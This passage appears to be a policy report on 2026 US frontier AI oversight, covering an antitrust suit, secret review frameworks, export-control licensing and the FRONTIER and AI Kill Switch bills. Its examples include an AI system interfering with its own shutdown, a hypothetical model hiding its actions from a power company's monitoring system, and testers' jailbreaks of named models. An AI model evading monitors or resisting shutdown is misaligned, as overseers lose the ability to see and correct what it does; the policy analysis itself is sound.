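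On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this makes subscriptions worth less.

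According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. By their own argument, a government rule that made every developer wait would avoid the antitrust problem, which is a good reason to prefer official review to a private pact. Amodei had seen the difficulty, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' talks "or at least" enabled them.

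The court may have to decide whether four public statements amount to an agreement. A ruling would clarify how much companies can do without the government, but not whether a developer that pauses alone falls behind. Anthropic's current pause can help answer that, because the company is now publicly traded and its quarterly results will show whether revenue growth slowed while competitors kept releasing models.

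Some people doubt that the companies want to be slowed down. A New York state legislator told Axios that technology companies have a long history of calling for one thing while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. The companies' lobbying on specific bills is better evidence of what they want than their essays are.

### Secrecy and the advantage of large companies

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish its AI review framework. Officials had shown it to a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework contains (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

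A company that has read the rules can prepare the right evidence, while a newcomer has to guess what evidence is needed. But even participants may have only a limited advantage. A source told Nolan that the framework covers "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either term.

Smaller developers of open-weight models may gain from their exemption, because they can launch without a review. But Nolan found that some of them worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". These developers weren't sure whether they could submit a model for review even if they wanted to.

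Purchasing rules and review times would show which effect is stronger. If large customers start to demand a federal review, the exemption will hurt the companies that receive it. If first-time applicants wait much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic for models with similar test results, the system favours companies that already know the process.

#### Why officials keep it secret

According to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026), officials cited national security when they stopped CAISI's public reports in June. A detailed report could show attackers which models are useful to them and which safeguards are weak. Gizmodo described another possible reason, a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much of that work the public sees.

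Some findings can still be published without helping attackers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that British testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, but it does not explain how to reproduce them.

People who disagree about regulation have criticised the secrecy. Transformer reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group sceptical of AI rules, accepts that the benchmark may need to be classified but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a press release from a Republican senator's office, argues that publication would help the United States keep its competitive edge. A judge or an inspector with a security clearance could read the seven pages and identify which parts would help an attacker.

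### Could officials abuse the power?

An administration that controls a company's launches can demand concessions in return. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written before the order, Loesel (2026) warns that officials might first ask for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask a company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy". Loesel points to China, where an algorithm registry that began as a light requirement became a licensing system with political tests. American courts protect speech far better than Chinese ones, but a company that needs a quick launch may give in without going to court.

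The US government already has interests of its own in these decisions. In spring 2026 it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer, one worry was that the company lacked the computing power to serve both them and the government. That is a customer's concern about its own supply and is unrelated to whether the model is safe. A few weeks earlier, the White House had barred the military from using Anthropic's model after the company tried to limit its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

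Officials also held back OpenAI's model, so none of this proves that the June order was a punishment. They treated OpenAI more mildly, which could be because of the companies' relations with the White House or just because Fable 5 was already on sale.

Companies may also try to use the system against each other. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the complaint about Fable 5 to officials. The company supplies Anthropic with computing power and has invested $50 billion in OpenAI. It may have been reporting a danger in good faith, but outsiders cannot check how officials weighed its interests.

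Evidence of political abuse would be two models with similar test results and safeguards being treated differently because of their companies' politics. Investigators would need the test scores, dates and reasons for each decision to check for this, and the government has published none of them.

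## What would make approval lawful and predictable?

In the United States, only Congress can create a general duty to get approval before releasing an AI model. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president or an agency that power. President Biden's 2023 AI order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump's June 2026 order invokes no such statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the courts would immediately stop an attempt to make the order's review compulsory.

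Mark and Scher also conclude that approval regulation would need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Requiring a licence for every frontier model would probably count as such a matter. Mark and Scher think emergency powers might cover a true emergency, but approval regulation is meant to apply long before one.

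### Export controls as a licensing power

In June, the Commerce Department had a licensing law it could use against Anthropic, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or reveals it to a foreigner inside the United States. Its order therefore depended on treating a foreigner's use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 as an export.

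The theory has a weak point, because Anthropic's customers receive a model's answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. In older guidance on cloud computing, the department generally did not treat remote use of software as an export if the user received no copy. The government could reply that an answer can itself contain sensitive technology, such as a working exploit. Lutnick lifted the controls before a court settled the question.

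Export law also gives the department little power over Americans who use an American model at home. They lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that can verify nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after an open-weight model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

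#### What a company can do about an order

A company that receives a letter like Anthropic's can apply for a licence. Department rules call for a decision, or a referral to the president, within 90 days. The company can also appeal to a senior official in the same department.

Going to court is harder because the 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated instead and restored access after 19 days, while a licence review might have taken 90 days.

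A request like the one OpenAI received gives a company even less to challenge. OpenAI could have refused and sued over any retaliation, but it would have had to prove that officials penalized it for refusing.

### Could a licence be a ban on speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which ban speech before it happens. Whether this matters for AI depends partly on whether a model counts as speech.

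One of the closest precedents also involved export controls. In the 1990s, US rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal district court accepted that software could be speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and its ruling is not binding precedent. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights.

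Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required officials to act within a short, fixed period and allow a prompt court decision. Applied to AI licensing, these protections would also help developers plan. If weights do count as speech, a licence with no deadline would be much easier to strike down than one with a 30-day limit.

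Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing requirement for releasing weights or selling access, even if the First Amendment applies, provided it has procedural safeguards. They think classifying AI research to stop scientists from publishing it would be harder to defend. A court would presume such a ban unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

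Open-weight models fall somewhere between these cases, because releasing one is both a product launch and a publication. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

The constitutional right to due process is a smaller obstacle. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A company whose model is already on sale would normally have a stronger claim to notice and a hearing than one still waiting for its first approval.

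Some consider slow rulemaking the largest obstacle to approval regulation. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its final choice. By the time it finishes, developers may have replaced the models that prompted the rule. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to use this procedure for danger thresholds and deadlines, but letting testers update individual test questions without it.

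### What the developers propose

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order. Khan (2026) analyses it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them, and a developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline.

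Khan points out that the requirement is only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, and there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the dangers it lists, such as loss of control. The blueprint would also override state laws. If Congress did that before the federal tests existed, California's working rules would disappear with nothing to replace them.

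Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The Commerce Department issued its order two days later.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
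2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would get roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices.
4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

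The second principle would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process". Amodei wants to avoid arbitrary and secret judgements, which Anthropic also complained about in June. But the essay is an early outline, and developers cannot plan around a process until Congress writes it.

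Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that under the pacing rule, a model that crossed a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, while OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws.

#### The 60 to 90 day wait

Parekh cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build later ones, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The wait would not by itself delay a public release, but it would slow the next model. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, as assumed earlier, a 60-day wait loses 10 days of progress and a 90-day wait loses 15. If it doubles the speed of research, the losses rise to 30 and 45 days.

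The wait could also outlast the model's time at the frontier. Mythos 5.2 came out 69 days after Mythos 5.1. If a 90-day wait had started when Mythos 5.1 was released, researchers could not have used it before Mythos 5.2 arrived. Lawmakers would have to decide whether each update starts a new wait. Amodei would limit the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but developers would not know which models qualify until someone defines "significantly".

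### The bills before Congress

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. They invited comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft ranges from workforce training to international standards. Its provisions for frontier developers cover transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

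On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of that draft into a bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Two days earlier, Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill to set up a framework for testing models before deployment (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

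None of these proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University, quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. A developer planning for 2027 can use the bills as a guide to what Congress might require, but has no new federal dates to plan around.

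#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model, much as California already does, but would not require approval before release. The largest companies would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to report the risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

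The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order:

- A **provisional order** needs only a preliminary decision by the Secretary and expires after 45 days at most. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
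- A **final order** needs written findings and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

The company can request a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, show the company the evidence and prove that the order is justified. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but it can challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

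The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction on that ground. This would rule out some uses of export controls like the one in June, but possibly not all, because officials could argue that they were acting against "diversion risks", the term in Lutnick's letters, rather than an imminent catastrophe.

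The bill leaves a larger gap because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less. An emergency order could not apply to those models, however dangerous they were, and the limits on other federal powers would not protect them either.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

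The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to slow down or shut off their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident that is listed in the act and happens outside testing. Listed incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak in Fable 5 would probably not have qualified.

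The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court read "such technology" to mean one particular model, the law would not cover a company's newest model, because it had earned nothing the year before. The department could correct this in its required annual update of the definitions.

#### Disclosure and an override

The Center for American Progress calls both bills early attempts to address the problem. It wants safeguards that apply to open-weight models and hold whichever legal power officials use. These safeguards would cover export controls more completely than the FRONTIER Act does.

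It also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions without passing a measure and presenting it to the president. A president who had approved the restriction could veto that measure, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to enact it. A developer that wants its model back within weeks would do better to go to court.

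### The proposals compared

| Feature | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's principles | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Severe risk", undefined | A model at or near the frontier | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million of computing to develop the system |
| Stage | Before release | Training, internal use and release | Report at release; emergency orders at any stage | After an incident |
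| Published standard | CAISI would develop methods | Thresholds still to be set | Definition of catastrophic risk in the bill | List of incidents in the bill |
| Deadline for officials | Yes, for the evaluation | Left to Congress | 30 days to decide after a hearing request | Five days to answer a petition |
| If officials are silent | The developer can launch | Left to Congress | A provisional order expires | The order stays in force |
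| Appeal | Less important, since CAISI cannot block a release | A defined process, still to be written | Hearing, then a federal court | Petition, then a federal appeals court |
| Confidentiality | Public reports with redactions | Sensitive details go to evaluators or regulators | Final orders public, with redactions | Companies' non-public information exempt from public requests |
| Updates | Timing of new reports unclear | New assessment at the start of training or internal use | New report after a substantial change; orders cover modified models | Officials revise the definitions yearly |

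The FRONTIER Act gives a planner the most detail and is unusually thorough about updates. An order against one model would also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Releasing a model's weights would count as a substantial modification and require a new report.

### When the agency misses its deadline

If an agency has not decided by a deadline, automatic approval, as in OpenAI's blueprint, protects the developer's schedule. Automatic refusal, as under a consent rule, instead protects the public when the agency is too small to do its job.

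The agency's size makes a large difference. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and each review takes 30 days. If the agency can review two models at once, it can finish about 24 of the 30 models each year. With automatic approval, about six models a year reach the public without a complete review. With automatic refusal, those six form a queue, and a developer applying at the end of the first year waits about three months for its review to begin.

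The better default also depends on how much testing remains. In the earlier invented example, a review prevents $500 million of expected damage and each day of delay costs the developer $8 million. If testers need 20 days beyond the deadline, waiting costs $160 million, which is worthwhile only if the remaining tests provide more than about a third of the review's total benefit. An agency that has barely started testing should therefore get more time than one that is only finishing its report.

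Each default encourages bad behaviour too. With automatic approval, a developer could answer questions slowly until the deadline passes. The law can prevent this by pausing the clock while the developer owes an answer. With automatic refusal, officials could keep a model off the market without giving a written reason or facing a court. Neither rule guarantees an early decision, since officials may use all the time they have, as the FDA often does with new drugs.

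US merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. They can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to block the deal they generally have to go to court.

A similar rule would suit models that stay on a developer's servers, because officials could still restrict them if they found a danger after the deadline. It would suit open-weight models less well, because officials cannot recall published weights. The case for automatic refusal is much stronger for those models, although a court might be less willing to accept it.

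### One model under two bills

The company in the 2027 calendar plans to give its model to partners on 1 September and launch it publicly on 29 September. Both bills let it keep those dates if nothing goes wrong, since neither requires advance approval.

Suppose instead that on 10 September the model hides some of its actions from the monitoring system of a power company that is trying it out. On 15 September, federal officials order the developer to suspend the model, then fail to answer anything the developer sends them.

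| Date | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Provisional order takes effect | Shutdown order takes effect |
| 17 September | Developer requests a hearing | Developer asks the department to reconsider |
| 22 September | Developer waits | Silence counts as a refusal |
| 17 October | Secretary misses the deadline for a decision | Order still in force |
| 30 October | Order expires and the developer can launch | Order still in force |
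| 14 November | Model on sale | Last day to ask a court for review |

The launch is 31 days late under the FRONTIER Act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it has no date, because the order does not expire and the bill sets no deadline for the court. If the developer went to court on 22 September and won six months later, it would launch in late March 2028, almost six months late.

The FRONTIER Act can also cause a long delay even when officials do their work. If the Secretary upheld the provisional order on 17 October and issued a final one a week later, the suspension could last until 22 January, 115 days after the planned launch. The Secretary could then renew it.

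Automatic expiry helps the developer whether or not the model is safe. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts, or a final order after the provisional order has expired. So if officials miss the October deadlines, the developer can relaunch a model that hid its actions inside a power company, even if nobody knows why it hid them.
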